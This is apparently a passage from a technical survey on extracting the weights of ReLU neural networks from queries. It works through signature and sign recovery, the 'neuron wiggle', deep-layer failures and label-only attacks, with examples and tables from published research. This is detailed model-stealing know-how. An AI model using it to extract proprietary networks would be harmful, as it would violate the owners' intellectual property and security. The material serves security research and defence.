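They measured the change of slope at a critical point along one input at a time. In the example, the slope at (1, 1) jumps by 6 along x₁ and by 3 along x₂. Increasing an input can cross the border in either direction, so these jumps give the relative sizes of the weights but not their relative signs. Increasing both inputs together gives a jump of 3, which is 6 − 3 rather than 6 + 3, so the weights must have opposite signs.

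The attacker still needs the sign of the whole row. With fewer neurons than inputs, the attacker can find an input that sets every hidden neuron's input to zero, then raise or lower one neuron's input from there. The output changes only if this turns the neuron on, which reveals the sign. This takes three queries per neuron, but attackers often lack this much control over the neurons in deeper networks.

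The team tested the attack on networks trained to read handwritten digits. The table shows how often the extracted network gave the same label as the original on 10,000 test images, averaged over five networks of each size.

| Parameters | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | about 150,000 | 100% |
| 25,000 | about 300,000 | 100% |
| 50,000 | about 600,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | about 1.2 million | 99.98% |

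The method uses about 12 queries per parameter at every network size. For any method, the number of queries must grow at least roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, because each query returns only a few numbers. The average error in the first layer's weights was 0.0000009, compared with 0.0025 for the side-channel attack by Batina and colleagues on a network of similar size.

Some extractions were much less accurate than the average. About one in 10,000 gradient estimates was badly wrong, and each bad estimate made one weight wrong. A single wrong weight has little effect by itself, but the attacker uses it to calculate the neuron's bias, and a wrong bias affects the neuron's output for every input. In the worst case, an extracted network with 128 hidden neurons agreed with its original on only 80% of labels. The team kept that network's extracted first-layer weights and used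 training to correct the biases and the output layer, which raised agreement to 99.75%.

Agreement on labels is also a lenient test. Carlini and colleagues evaluated the 2019 attack on a 784-128-1 network and found that the largest weight error was about 0.29 and that the output error was at most about 28 on all but a billionth of inputs. Their own 2020 attack reduced that bound to about 10⁻⁸ with roughly two and a half times as many queries.

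All of these measurements need precise outputs. A common 16-bit number format stores values near 14 in steps of about 0.008. At the critical point (1, 1), moving x₂ up or down by 0.001 gives outputs of 14.002 and 14.001. Both round to 14, so the bend can't be detected. Moving by 0.1 gives a jump in slope of about 3.05, close to the true value of 3, but in a larger network a step that long may switch other neurons on or off.

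For this reason, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) considers the existing attacks inapplicable to its own 16-bit convolutional networks. But low precision isn't a complete defence. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a ReLU layer inside a 16-bit Transformer block, the kind of unit most language models are built from. They tested synthetic blocks rather than blocks from an actual language model. Finally, they adjusted all the recovered parameters together to fit the block's outputs, which left an output error of about 0.1% in the same 16-bit format.

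### Folded borders in deeper networks

If the network has a second hidden layer, a search along a line finds bends from both layers mixed together. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that you can tell which layer a bend belongs to from the shape of its neuron's border. A first-layer neuron's border is a flat hyperplane, but a deeper neuron's border folds wherever it crosses the border of a neuron in an earlier layer, because the deeper neuron's inputs bend there.

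In the running example, suppose f(x) − 14 is the input to a neuron in a second hidden layer. That neuron switches where f(x) = 14. Its border is the line 8x₁ − x₂ = 7 where both first-layer neurons are on, and the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 where only the second is on. The two lines meet at (1, 1), on the border of the first neuron. The angle between them depends on the weight connecting the first neuron to the new one, so an attacker who already knows the first layer can calculate that weight from the angle, up to the usual scaling.

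Rolnick and Körding proved that, apart from exceptional cases, the borders determine the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling. The borders also determine the number of layers and the size of each, so the attacker doesn't need to know these in advance. When two borders cross and one folds, it belongs to the deeper neuron, and if neither folds, the neurons are in the same layer.

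The proof requires the borders of every pair of connected neurons to cross somewhere, but some pairs' borders never cross. For example, if one neuron is always off when an earlier one is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect the output, so no attacker could determine that weight from queries.

To find the first layer, the algorithm locates bends in the output along many random lines and fits a hyperplane to the points around each bend. If the output also bends at distant points on that hyperplane, the border is flat and belongs to the first layer. For the second layer, the algorithm follows each remaining border to where it crosses first-layer borders and measures how the border folds there.

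In experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. The researchers acknowledged that adding noise to the outputs would defeat it. A more immediate obstacle was the number of queries it needed. In the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, the algorithm used about 4.2 million queries to recover a 10-10-10-1 network, which has only 210 weights. It failed in all ten attempts on a 10-20-20-1 network.

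## Extracting deeper networks layer by layer, 2020

Rolnick and Körding's algorithm needed millions of queries even for a tiny deep network. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues extracted small deep networks with far fewer queries by using the one-layer attack repeatedly. Once the attacker recovers the first hidden layer, they can calculate its output for any input. The remaining layers form a network with one fewer hidden layer, whose inputs are the outputs of the recovered layer. The attacker repeats the process until only the linear output layer is left, and earlier queries provide enough equations to solve for it.

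For each hidden layer, the attacker first finds every neuron's signature, meaning its weights and bias up to one unknown factor, and then the factor's sign. Without the signs, the attacker can't calculate what the layer passes to the next one.

### Telling the layers apart

Take the two hidden neurons from the earlier example and call them P and Q. Their outputs are

p = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5)

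The example network now has a second hidden layer. One neuron in that layer, R, has the input 3p + 2q − 14 and an outgoing weight of 5.

The one-layer calculation still works for P. Close to one of P's critical points, no other neuron switches, so the layers after P multiply its output by a fixed number. If R is the only second-layer neuron that is on, that number is 3·5 = 15, and the gradient of the output jumps by 15·(2, −1) = (30, −15) at the border. Dividing by the first entry gives (1, −0.5), the same ratios as before.

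However, a search along a random line also finds critical points of R. To separate the layers, Carlini and colleagues ran the first-layer calculation on every critical point and kept only the results that appeared more than once. P gives (1, −0.5) everywhere on its border, but R's border is folded, so its results vary. At (0.5, −3), where P and Q are both on, the gradient jumps by 5·(8, −1) and the calculation gives (1, −0.125). At (0, 2), where P is off, the jump is 5·(2, 2) and the result is (1, 1). If the search finds every neuron equally often, the attacker needs well over N log N critical points to be confident of having at least two for each of a network's N neurons.

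After recovering a layer, the attacker can calculate where a search line will cross that layer's borders. Searching only between these crossings avoids using queries to find neurons that are already known.

A deeper neuron can also pass the repetition test. R gives (1, 1) again at (−1, 3), because P is off and Q is on there too. Carlini and colleagues considered it exceedingly unlikely that a deeper neuron would give consistent results, since different neurons would usually be on at two random critical points. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) showed that such repeats do occur, and that in deeper networks the attack can misidentify them as neurons of the layer it is recovering.

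### Solving for weights behind another layer

To measure P's weights, the attacker can change x₁ and x₂ one at a time. R's inputs are p and q, which the attacker can change only indirectly. At R's critical point (0.5, −3), p is 3 and q is 2.5. Raising x₁ by a small amount t raises p by 2t and q by t, while raising x₂ by t lowers p by t and raises q by t. The attacker knows this from the recovered first layer and measures slope jumps of 40 along x₁ and −5 along x₂. If w_p and w_q are R's weights multiplied by the unknown factor, then

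2w_p + w_q = 40

−w_p + w_q = −5

The solution is w_p = 15 and w_q = 10, which is 5·(3, 2). R's input is zero at the critical point, so 15·3 + 10·2.5 + b = 0, and b is −70, or 5·(−14).

For a larger layer, the attacker measures the jumps along many random directions in the input space and solves the equations by least squares.

At (0, 2) the same method recovers only part of the row. P is off there, so no small change to the input affects p, and w_p drops out of the equations. On average about half of a layer's neurons are off at a given input, so a single critical point usually reveals about half of a row in the next layer. An input that turned on every neuron in the previous layer would reveal the whole row, but the attacker generally can't find one on the border of the neuron being recovered.

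Carlini and colleagues instead merged partial rows from several critical points. Suppose a neuron has weights (2, −1, 3, 4). One critical point gives (1, −0.5, 1.5, ?) and another gives (?, 1, −3, −4). Multiplying the second row by −0.5 makes the two shared entries match, so the attacker merges the rows into (1, −0.5, 1.5, 2), which is half the true row.

One shared entry is enough to calculate the factor of −0.5, but the attacker needs more to check that the two rows come from the same neuron, because some factor will always make a single pair of entries match. To allow for rounding in the measurements, the attack counted two entries as equal if they differed by less than 10⁻⁵. It linked two rows only if the number of matching entries exceeded the logarithm of the number of network inputs. The same check filters out critical points from deeper layers, whose partial rows usually don't fit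 together.

Some entries may still be missing if a neuron in the previous layer is rarely on. To find them, the attacker moves along the target neuron's border to a region where that earlier neuron is on. The attacker can use the recovered layers to calculate, without any queries, where the target's border will meet an earlier neuron's border and fold, but then has to find the direction it takes after the fold. Carlini and colleagues searched for bends around the edge of a small square centred on the meeting point. The two borders cross the edge four times, and discarding the crossings of the known border shows where the target's border continues. They doubled the size of the square until it reached another border, since crossings further away give a more accurate direction.

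In a space with hundreds of dimensions, there are many ways to move along a border. The attack compared 1,000 random directions and took the one that brought the missing neuron closest to switching. This needed several orders of magnitude fewer queries than moving at random.

### Keeping rounding errors from growing

With exact arithmetic, these steps would find the signatures in a network of any depth, apart from unlucky cases. In practice, rounding left an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights. The attacker uses those weights to calculate the inputs to the second layer, where the error grew to about 10⁻⁴. By the third layer, the calculated inputs could be so far from the true ones that the attack failed.

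Carlini and colleagues therefore refined each layer before starting on the next. Suppose the attacker's first estimate of P's row is (1, −0.499), with a bias of −0.5. According to this estimate, P's border passes through (0.5, 0) and (5.49, 10). The attacker searches for a bend close to each of these points and finds the true border at (0.5, 0) and (5.5, 10). If the corrected row is (1, w) with bias b, then

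0.5 + b = 0

5.5 + 10w + b = 0

so b = −0.5 and w = −0.5, which are the correct values. This calculation depends only on where the bends are, and not on how sharply the output turns at them. The points can also be far apart, so a small error in the position of one of them hardly affects w. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the attacker first passes each point through the layers already recovered, and uses one critical point per unknown weight or more.

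Refinement reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ (3 × 10⁻⁵) to 2⁻³⁵ (3 × 10⁻¹¹) or better. The search sometimes found the border of a neighbouring neuron instead, and a few such mistakes can ruin a least-squares fit. The team shortened the search until about half the attempts found nothing, which eliminated wrong borders faster than right ones. They also used a fitting method that tolerates outliers. If refinement still didn't improve the estimate, they kept the original.

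Later researchers disagreed about whether refinement is worth the time it takes. In experiments for *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, it took up to 33 times as long as the rest of the signature recovery on networks trained to read handwritten digits. The paper recommends skipping it when 32-bit accuracy is enough, or running it in parallel with work on the next layer. But those experiments didn't get past the third hidden layer. Liu and colleagues, who extracted networks with eight hidden layers, found that accumulated errors prevent the deeper layers from being recovered. They kept the refinement and reduced the work it required by collecting many critical points at the start and reusing them.

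### What the attack recovered

The table compares the 2020 attack with earlier attacks on the same networks, by Jagielski and colleagues for those with one hidden layer and by Rolnick and Körding for the deeper ones. The error is the largest difference between a true weight and its extracted value, after matching the neurons and their scales.

| Network | Weights | Queries, 2020 attack | Error, 2020 attack | Queries, earlier attack | Error, earlier attack |
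|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 | 2^−30.2 | 2^18.2 | 2^−1.7 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 | 2^−29.4 | 2^20.2 | 2^−1.8 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2^16.0 | 2^−36 | 2^22 | 2^−12 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 2^17.1 | 2^−37 | 2^25 | failed |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 | 2^−27.1 | not reported | not reported |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 | 2^−39.7 | not reported | not reported |

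The original paper lists 420 parameters for the 10-20-20-1 network, but its layers contain 200, 400 and 20 weights, which add up to 620.

The 2020 attack extracted the 784-128-1 network in less than an hour with about three million queries, and no weight was off by more than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. On networks with one hidden layer, the attack was more precise than earlier ones, but it saved queries only on deeper networks. For the 10-10-10-1 network, it needed about 65,000 queries, one sixty-fourth as many as Rolnick and Körding's algorithm.

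Deeper networks still needed more queries per weight. The attack used about 30 on the 784-128-1 network, 92 on the 80-40-20-1 network, and more than 200 on the one with three hidden layers. The deeper networks were also tiny, with no more than 20 neurons in any hidden layer except the first hidden layer of the largest network, which had 40. According to *Beyond Slow Signs*, the tests used networks trained on random data, which are easier to extract. In that paper's own tests on 784-64-64-1 networks, recovering the second layer's signatures took 135 seconds when the network was trained on random data and 496 or 4,650 seconds when it was trained on handwritten digits, depending on the random seed for training. Many neurons in networks trained on digits rarely switch on, which makes their critical points hard to find.

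All these results depend on the assumptions given earlier: a known architecture, arbitrary inputs and complete 64-bit outputs from a ReLU network. The attacker knows from the architecture how many neurons to find before moving on to the next layer. Attacks on networks with smooth activation functions came later. The team acknowledged that adding noise, detecting the attack or returning only labels would easily defeat this version.

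For simplicity, they also assumed that the network has a single output. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) found that using further outputs can make the attack more accurate. If P affects one output with a weight of 3 and another with a weight of 1, the gradients of the two outputs jump by (6, −3) and (2, −1). Both are multiples of P's row, so the attacker has two noisy measurements of the same ratios and can combine them without extra queries. Abad and colleagues compared this with the single-output method in 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, and the improvement was clearest in 32-bit.

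### Trying every combination of signs

In some deep networks, the attacker can find the signs one neuron at a time, as in the one-layer attack, by changing one neuron's value while keeping the others in its layer constant. This requires at least as many independent directions in which the layer's inputs can change as the layer has neurons. ReLUs in earlier layers reduce the number of these directions. Canales-Martínez and colleagues explain that if a network has d inputs and d neurons in its first layer, about half of those neurons are off at a typical input, which leaves about d/2 independent directions for the second layer. As a rough rule, the method therefore works if each layer is about half the size of the one before, as in the 80-40-20-1 network.

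This method can't work for an expansive layer, which has more neurons than inputs. If a layer has 20 neurons and 10 inputs, keeping the values of 19 neurons fixed imposes 19 conditions on the 10 inputs, and normally the only way to satisfy them all is to leave the inputs unchanged. Carlini and colleagues conceded that almost all interesting networks have an expansive layer somewhere.

For these networks they guessed the signs of a whole layer and tested each guess. For the last hidden layer, a guess is right if some linear output layer reproduces the network's outputs. For earlier layers, the test uses critical points of a neuron in the next layer, where that neuron's input is zero. If the signs are right, a single set of weights and a bias must give zero at all of these points.

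In the example, the attacker can test the signs of P and Q with four critical points of R. The table shows the inputs to P and Q at each point, followed by the values of (p, q) that the attacker would calculate under three of the four possible guesses.

| Input to P | Input to Q | Both signs right | P's sign wrong | Q's sign wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | (3, 2.5) | (0, 2.5) | (3, 0) |
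| 2 | 4 | (2, 4) | (0, 4) | (2, 0) |
| −3 | 7 | (0, 7) | (3, 7) | (0, 0) |
| 4.67 | −1 | (4.67, 0) | (0, 0) | (4.67, 1) |

With the right signs, 3p + 2q − 14 is zero in every row, up to the rounding of 4.67. With P's sign wrong, the last row forces the bias to be zero, the first row then forces the weight on q to be zero, and the third forces the weight on p to be zero. The attacker rejects this guess because the neuron's weights and bias would all be zero. The other wrong guesses fail in the same way.

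Each neuron must be on at some of the points and off at others. Without the last row, a wrong sign for Q would make q zero at every point, so any weight on q would appear to fit. The attacker collects such points by following R's border across the borders of P and Q, using the same method that fills in missing weights.

The attacker can reuse these points for every guess, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The computing time grows much faster, because a layer with n neurons has 2^n combinations of signs. That is about a thousand for 10 neurons, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. *Beyond Slow Signs* reports that, on a laptop processor, the search on the second layer of small networks took just over three minutes with 20 neurons, and would take about 36 hours with 25 and about 62 days with 30. Finding the signatures of those 30 neurons took 42 seconds.

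The 784-128-1 network did not require this search because its hidden layer has far fewer neurons than inputs. According to Canales-Martínez and colleagues, the attack is practical beyond the first layer only for layers of up to a few tens of neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁷⁷ combinations of signs, too many for any computer to try. In 2023, the group published a way to find the signs in polynomial time.

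## Finding each neuron's sign, and where deep extraction breaks down

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search through sign combinations with three methods whose running time grows as a power of the number of neurons, rather than doubling with each added neuron. All three require the attacker to already have the signatures of the layer under attack and all the parameters of the earlier layers.

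### Solving for which neurons are on

Take the earlier network in which P and Q are the only hidden neurons and the output is 3p + 2q. The attacker knows both signatures but not the signs, and provisionally writes the neurons' inputs as

P̂ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5

Q̂ = x₁ + x₂ + 5

Away from critical points, a small change in the output equals c_P times the change in P̂ plus c_Q times the change in Q̂, where c_P and c_Q are fixed. If a neuron is off, its multiplier is zero.

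At (0, 0), raising x₁ by 0.1 raises P̂ and Q̂ by 0.1 each, and the output rises by 0.2. Raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers P̂ by 0.05 and raises Q̂ by 0.1, and the output again rises by 0.2. This gives two equations:

0.1c_P + 0.1c_Q = 0.2

−0.05c_P + 0.1c_Q = 0.2

The solution is c_P = 0 and c_Q = 2, so P is off at (0, 0) and Q is on. The formulas give P̂ = −0.5 and Q̂ = 5 there, so both signs are right. If the attacker had written P's input with the opposite sign, as −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, its value there would be positive even though P is off, so they would know to flip the sign.

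The method finds the signs of all n neurons in a layer at once, using only n + 1 queries. But like the 2020 method that finds signs one at a time, it needs n independent directions in the layer's inputs, so beyond the first two layers it works only if the network narrows quickly. If a network has at least as many inputs as first-layer neurons, the attacker can usually find an input that turns on every neuron in the first layer, so no directions are lost before the second layer.

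Deeper layers rarely allow this. In the largest network the team studied, which had 256 neurons in each hidden layer, an average of 127 independent directions remained after the first hidden layer, 80 after the second, 71 after the third and 68 after each of the others. That leaves about 68 independent equations, too few to determine 256 unknowns. The number of directions levels off because each layer's weights mix those that remain before the next ReLUs block some of the outputs.

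### Nudging one neuron in both directions

For these layers, Canales-Martínez and colleagues invented the neuron wiggle. The attacker starts at one of the neuron's critical points and changes the input slightly in a direction that affects this neuron most, then makes the opposite change from the same point. The ReLU blocks the change on the side where the neuron is off, so the output should move more on the side where it is on. The best direction for the layer's inputs is parallel to the neuron's row of weights, and the attacker can find this direction without knowing the sign.

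At P's critical point (1, 1), a step of (0.2, −0.1) changes P's true input by 0.5 and Q's by 0.1. The output changes as follows.

| New input | Change due to P | Change due to Q | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.9) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| (0.8, 1.1) | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The larger change is at (1.2, 0.9), so P must be on there. P̂ is also positive there, so its sign is right.

The other neurons can make this comparison give the wrong sign. If P's outgoing weight were −0.3 instead of 3, P would contribute −0.15 at (1.2, 0.9), and the total change there would be only 0.05, so the larger change would be on the wrong side. When the target neuron and the others push the output in opposite directions, the comparison gives the right sign only if the target's contribution is more than twice as large as the others' combined contribution.

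In a deep network, a neuron's effect on the output depends on which later neurons are on, so it differs between critical points. The attacker therefore repeats the test at many critical points and takes a majority vote. The confidence is the share of votes for the winning sign, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.

The attacker can't always move a deep layer's inputs parallel to the neuron's row, so they use the closest direction available. By the team's rough estimate for random weights, having only d independent directions for n neurons multiplies the target's contribution by √(d/n) and leaves the interference about the same. With 68 directions and 256 neurons, the factor is about 0.52. The wiggle gradually becomes less reliable as the number of directions falls, while the system of equations fails as soon as there are too few. The wiggle also needs numerical outputs. Label-only attacks, such as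 the one in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, instead find signs from the geometry of the boundary between labels.

### Signs in the last hidden layer

Voting across critical points doesn't help in the last hidden layer. No ReLUs follow it, so each neuron has the same effect on the output at every critical point, and the votes for a neuron's sign can all be wrong.

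The third method takes advantage of these fixed effects. The attacker measures each neuron's outgoing weight from the size of its bend, which is the same for either sign. In the example, the outgoing weights are 6 for P̂ and 2 for Q̂. Let s_P be 1 if P̂ has the right sign and 0 if it has the wrong one, and define s_Q similarly. Then

f(x) = 6[s_P ReLU(P̂) + (1 − s_P) ReLU(−P̂)] + 2[s_Q ReLU(Q̂) + (1 − s_Q) ReLU(−Q̂)] + b

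The attacker can calculate every ReLU in this formula, so each query gives a linear equation in s_P, s_Q and the output bias b. Queries at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (13, 3) return 10, 14 and 108. The only solution is s_P = 1, s_Q = 1 and b = 0, so both signs are right. Measuring the bends first leaves one unknown per neuron, plus the bias. The similar equations of Milli and colleagues have two unknowns per neuron.

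### The test on a large image classifier

The team tested the methods on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and about 1.2 million parameters. They used the system of equations for the first two hidden layers, the wiggle for the next five and the third method for the last.

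The wiggle used 200 critical points per neuron. In the five layers that relied on it, it initially got three of 1,280 signs wrong, all in the seventh layer and all with low confidence (one vote was 105 to 95). When tried on all eight layers for comparison, it got ten of 2,048 signs wrong.

Finding each neuron's sign took about four minutes on average. The team calculated that a computer with 256 cores could work on a whole layer at once and finish the network in about half an hour. The 2020 method would have had to search 2²⁵⁶ combinations of signs for each layer.

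The half hour covers only finding the signs. The team assumed the attacker already had every signature, and they did not run the 2020 signature attack on this network. The experiment therefore removed one obstacle to extracting a network of this size, but nobody had extracted the whole network from queries.

The wiggle also worked when layers had more neurons than the network had inputs. On an artificial network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons, it found every sign in the first two hidden layers, and the third method found the rest. The team expected the wiggle to do worse in narrow layers, where the neurons' weight rows are more likely to point in similar directions.

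### Signatures take most of the time

In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues combined the 2020 signature attack and the wiggle in one program and timed both steps on the same networks. The wiggle had seemed slower than it was partly because its original software used a slower way of querying the network. The table shows the times for the second layer of a 100-50-50-1 network.

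| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Signatures, earlier method | 207 seconds |
| Signs, original wiggle software | 845 seconds |
| Signs, wiggle in the combined program | 20 seconds |
| Signs, with 15 critical points per neuron instead of 200 | 1.8 seconds |

On ten small networks, using fewer critical points made sign recovery 11 to 16 times faster. Even with the team's other improvements, the total time for the layer fell by a factor of at most 1.21 on nine of the ten, because finding signatures took most of that time.

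The team also tested a 784-64-64-1 network trained on handwritten digits. The paper lists 16,721 parameters for this network, but its layer sizes imply 54,465. The team's changes reduced the extraction time from 150 minutes to 98, of which the first layer took 90. Both times exclude refining the weights and assume that the attacker has recovered every earlier layer perfectly.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected that testing more critical points would correct the few wrong signs. Foerster and colleagues found that confidence in a neuron's sign usually settled after about ten votes and that more votes didn't help. The difficult neurons have weights similar to those of other neurons in the layer, so a nudge meant for one also moves the others. When the team shifted a difficult neuron's weights even closer to those of the similar neurons, the vote gave the wrong sign with high confidence.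 High confidence is therefore good evidence that a sign is right, but it doesn't guarantee it.

In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, one wrong sign in the second layer reduced the extracted copy's agreement with the original's predictions to about 95%, and five wrong signs reduced it to between 55% and 68%. When an attacker works layer by layer, a single wrong sign makes signature recovery fail in the next layer.

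Foerster and colleagues proposed using this failure as a test. The attacker would try every combination of signs for the low-confidence neurons and keep the one that lets the next layer's extraction succeed. They considered this manageable for up to ten such neurons per layer, or as many as 1,024 parallel extractions. They didn't implement the test, and it would bring back the exponential search on a smaller scale. Also, in 4 of the 13 networks they checked, one of the wrong signs fell outside the low-confidence group.

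### Why signature recovery fails in deeper layers

Foerster and colleagues also attacked a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. After 36 hours they had recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer, even though they gave the attack the correct parameters of the first three layers. Liu and colleagues traced such failures to two problems that more computing time does not solve.

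One problem is a shortage of independent equations. To find a neuron's weights at a critical point, the attacker needs at least one independent direction for each neuron that is on in the previous layer. If only two first-layer neurons are on, changes to the input can move the second layer in at most two independent directions, even if three of its neurons are on.

Suppose that a third-layer neuron has weights (a, b, c) = (1, 2, 3) on three second-layer neurons. At one critical point, the attacker can change the second layer's outputs only by combinations of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The slope jumps in these two directions have a ratio of 4 to 2, which gives

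a + c = 2b

The true weights satisfy this equation, but so do (1, 1, 1), and the 2020 attack may settle on a wrong solution. At another of the neuron's critical points, other first-layer neurons are on, and the available directions are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The slope jumps there are equal, so

a + b = c

Together the equations give b = 2a and c = 3a, which is the neuron's signature.

Liu and colleagues combined critical points in this way, but they had to avoid combining points from different neurons. With only three weights, two such equations always have a common solution, even if they describe different neurons. The team therefore combined two points only when the points shared enough active neurons to give more equations than unknowns. Equations from different neurons would then almost certainly have no common solution.

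In the fourth layer of a 784-input network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the critical points gave a unique solution on their own. Combining them in pairs made at least 90% usable. The shortage gets worse with depth because each additional layer may also have too few neurons on. The analysis by Abad and colleagues implies that extra outputs don't help, because the slope jumps of all the outputs at a critical point are multiples of the same vector.

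The 2020 attack can also mistake deeper neurons for neurons in the target layer, as with R's repeated ratios of (1, 1) in the earlier example. Liu and colleagues showed that this can happen whenever the same neurons are on in the layers between the deeper neuron and the target layer.

To detect such neurons, they calculated where a border would continue if it belonged to the target layer, and checked up to 100 of these places on the real network. If R were in the target layer, for instance, its result at (0, 2) would put its border along the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. That line passes through (2, 0), but the output doesn't bend there, so R must be in a deeper layer. Some deeper neurons pass this test, so they also discarded groups of matching results that were unusually small, were missing many weights or often matched points they had already identified as deeper.

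False matches are less common in wide networks. When the team searched for fourth-layer neurons in a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons each, they found 189 groups of at least three matching critical points, and only three of those groups came from deeper layers. But comparison time grows at least with the square of the number of points, and the team reached the limits of their hardware.

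Duan and Tang (2026), in *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, sort the points before calculating most of the signatures. They search along three parallel lines in the same plane. The lines x₂ = 0, 2 and 4 cross P's border at x₁ = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and these three points lie on a straight line. The same lines cross R's border at x₁ = 0.875, 0 and −2. These points don't lie on a straight line, so R's border bends.

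On the network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, this reduced the time for finding first-layer signatures to 1.7% of that of existing methods. For the second layer, the time fell to 3.7% and the number of queries to 0.1%. The second-layer version searches the region where every first-layer neuron is on, so the network must have more inputs than first-layer neurons. The method doesn't extend to the deeper layers where the 2020 attack failed.

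### From queries to a complete network

Liu and colleagues also found a way to avoid relying on low-confidence votes. They first run the wiggle on every neuron in a layer, then set up the system of equations at an input where many of the neurons are off. Suppose the layer has eight neurons but the system supplies only six independent equations. To remove two unknowns, the attacker picks the two neurons that the wiggle most confidently identifies as off at that input, sets their multiples to zero and solves for the other six.

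To get more equations, they combined measurements from neighbouring regions where different neurons are on in earlier layers but the later layers behave the same way. In some layers, this gave enough equations to find every sign without the wiggle. In tests on the 1.2-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, while the combined method got none wrong. As in the original experiment, they assumed that the attacker had already recovered the preceding layers correctly.

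They then ran the complete attack on smaller networks, using only queries and the known architecture. The table gives the results for two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on handwritten digits.

| | CIFAR-10 network | Digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3,072 | 784 |
| Total time | 19.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Queries | about 930 million | about 300 million |
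| Weights recovered | 99.90% | 99.68% |
| Coverage | 73% | 75% |
| Relative output error | at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ on 74% of inputs | at most 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ on 75% of inputs |

The percentage of weights recovered counts only those that can affect the output. Coverage is the share of inputs on which none of the missing weights matters. Coverage is much lower than the percentage of weights recovered because most of a network's weights are in its first layer, which is easy to extract. The CIFAR-10 network has 24,576 weights in its first layer and 64 in each other hidden layer, so missing a few deeper weights hardly changes the percentage but can affect many inputs.

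The team estimated coverage on random inputs from a region extending about 1,000 from zero in each direction, far beyond the usual range of pixel values. Coverage may therefore differ on ordinary images.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Liu and colleagues call this the first complete extraction in polynomial time and say that the attack consistently recovers at least eight layers. The complete attack did so on both networks in the table, but it stopped at the seventh layer on a third network, which had 16 neurons per hidden layer. All three networks are far smaller than the one on which Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested sign recovery.

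### Missing weights and rounding errors

Some weights are missing because the attack hasn't found the right critical points, but others can't be recovered no matter how many it finds. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x + w·ReLU(x − 1)), where w is positive, its only critical point is at x = 0, where it switches on. The inner neuron stays off until x = 1, so measurements at x = 0 can't determine w, even though w affects the output for every x above 1.

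In separate tests of each layer of the digit network, doubling the critical points from 3,000 to 6,000 cut the number of weights missing for lack of suitable points from 11 to 5. The number of hidden weights stayed at eight, and coverage rose by less than one percentage point. In the complete attack on the same network, one hidden weight in the seventh layer affected 11% of inputs.

Neurons that never switch are easier to handle. The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off. One that is always on computes a linear function, which the attacker can merge into the next layer without knowing the neuron's sign or bias. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) describes the same approach for label-only attacks. The copy is exact only for inputs on which the neuron is in fact on.

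Neurons that switch only occasionally are harder to extract, because the attacker has few critical points and can't safely ignore either state. In the CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues extracted, one fourth-layer neuron was on for 98% of inputs. The attack missed one of its weights, and this error affected 23% of inputs.

Rounding errors also limit the depth of the complete attack. Liu and colleagues reduced them by bringing the recovered neurons to similar scales before solving the equations. In one layer, this made the partial weights about ten times as precise. In wider networks, they also refined the weights using only sharp bends, whose positions are easier to measure.

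These changes weren't enough for the network with 16 neurons per layer. When the team supplied the correct parameters of all preceding layers, the attack recovered at least 93% of the weights that mattered in each hidden layer from the fourth to the eighth. When it used its own estimates instead, it found only 12 of the 16 signatures in the seventh layer, and these weren't precise enough to determine the signs.

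All of these attacks used 64-bit outputs. With less precise outputs, an attacker can measure slopes over longer intervals to reduce the effect of rounding, but must check that no other neuron switches within an interval. Abad and colleagues found that this check becomes unreliable at low precision, so longer intervals can make the recovered weights less accurate.

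## Extraction when the network returns only a label

The attacks on hidden layers described so far all measure how fast the output changes. A service that returns only labels seems to prevent this, because the label is the same on both sides of almost every critical point. Chen and colleagues note that the four groups behind the main raw-output attacks each described hiding the scores as a defence.

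In 1991, Baum published an algorithm that provably learns networks of up to four neurons from labels, though only approximately. Attackers could also recover a linear classifier from its labels, or train a copy on them, as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2016. Computing the weights of a deep ReLU network from labels alone remained an open problem until 2024.

### A boundary made of flat pieces

An attacker who sees only labels can still find the label boundary, where the predicted class changes and the scores of two classes are equal. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the difference between these scores is a linear function of the input, so the boundary is flat. Where the boundary crosses a neuron's border, the linear function changes and the boundary bends. An input at such a bend is called a dual point because it lies on the label boundary and is also a critical point of a neuron.

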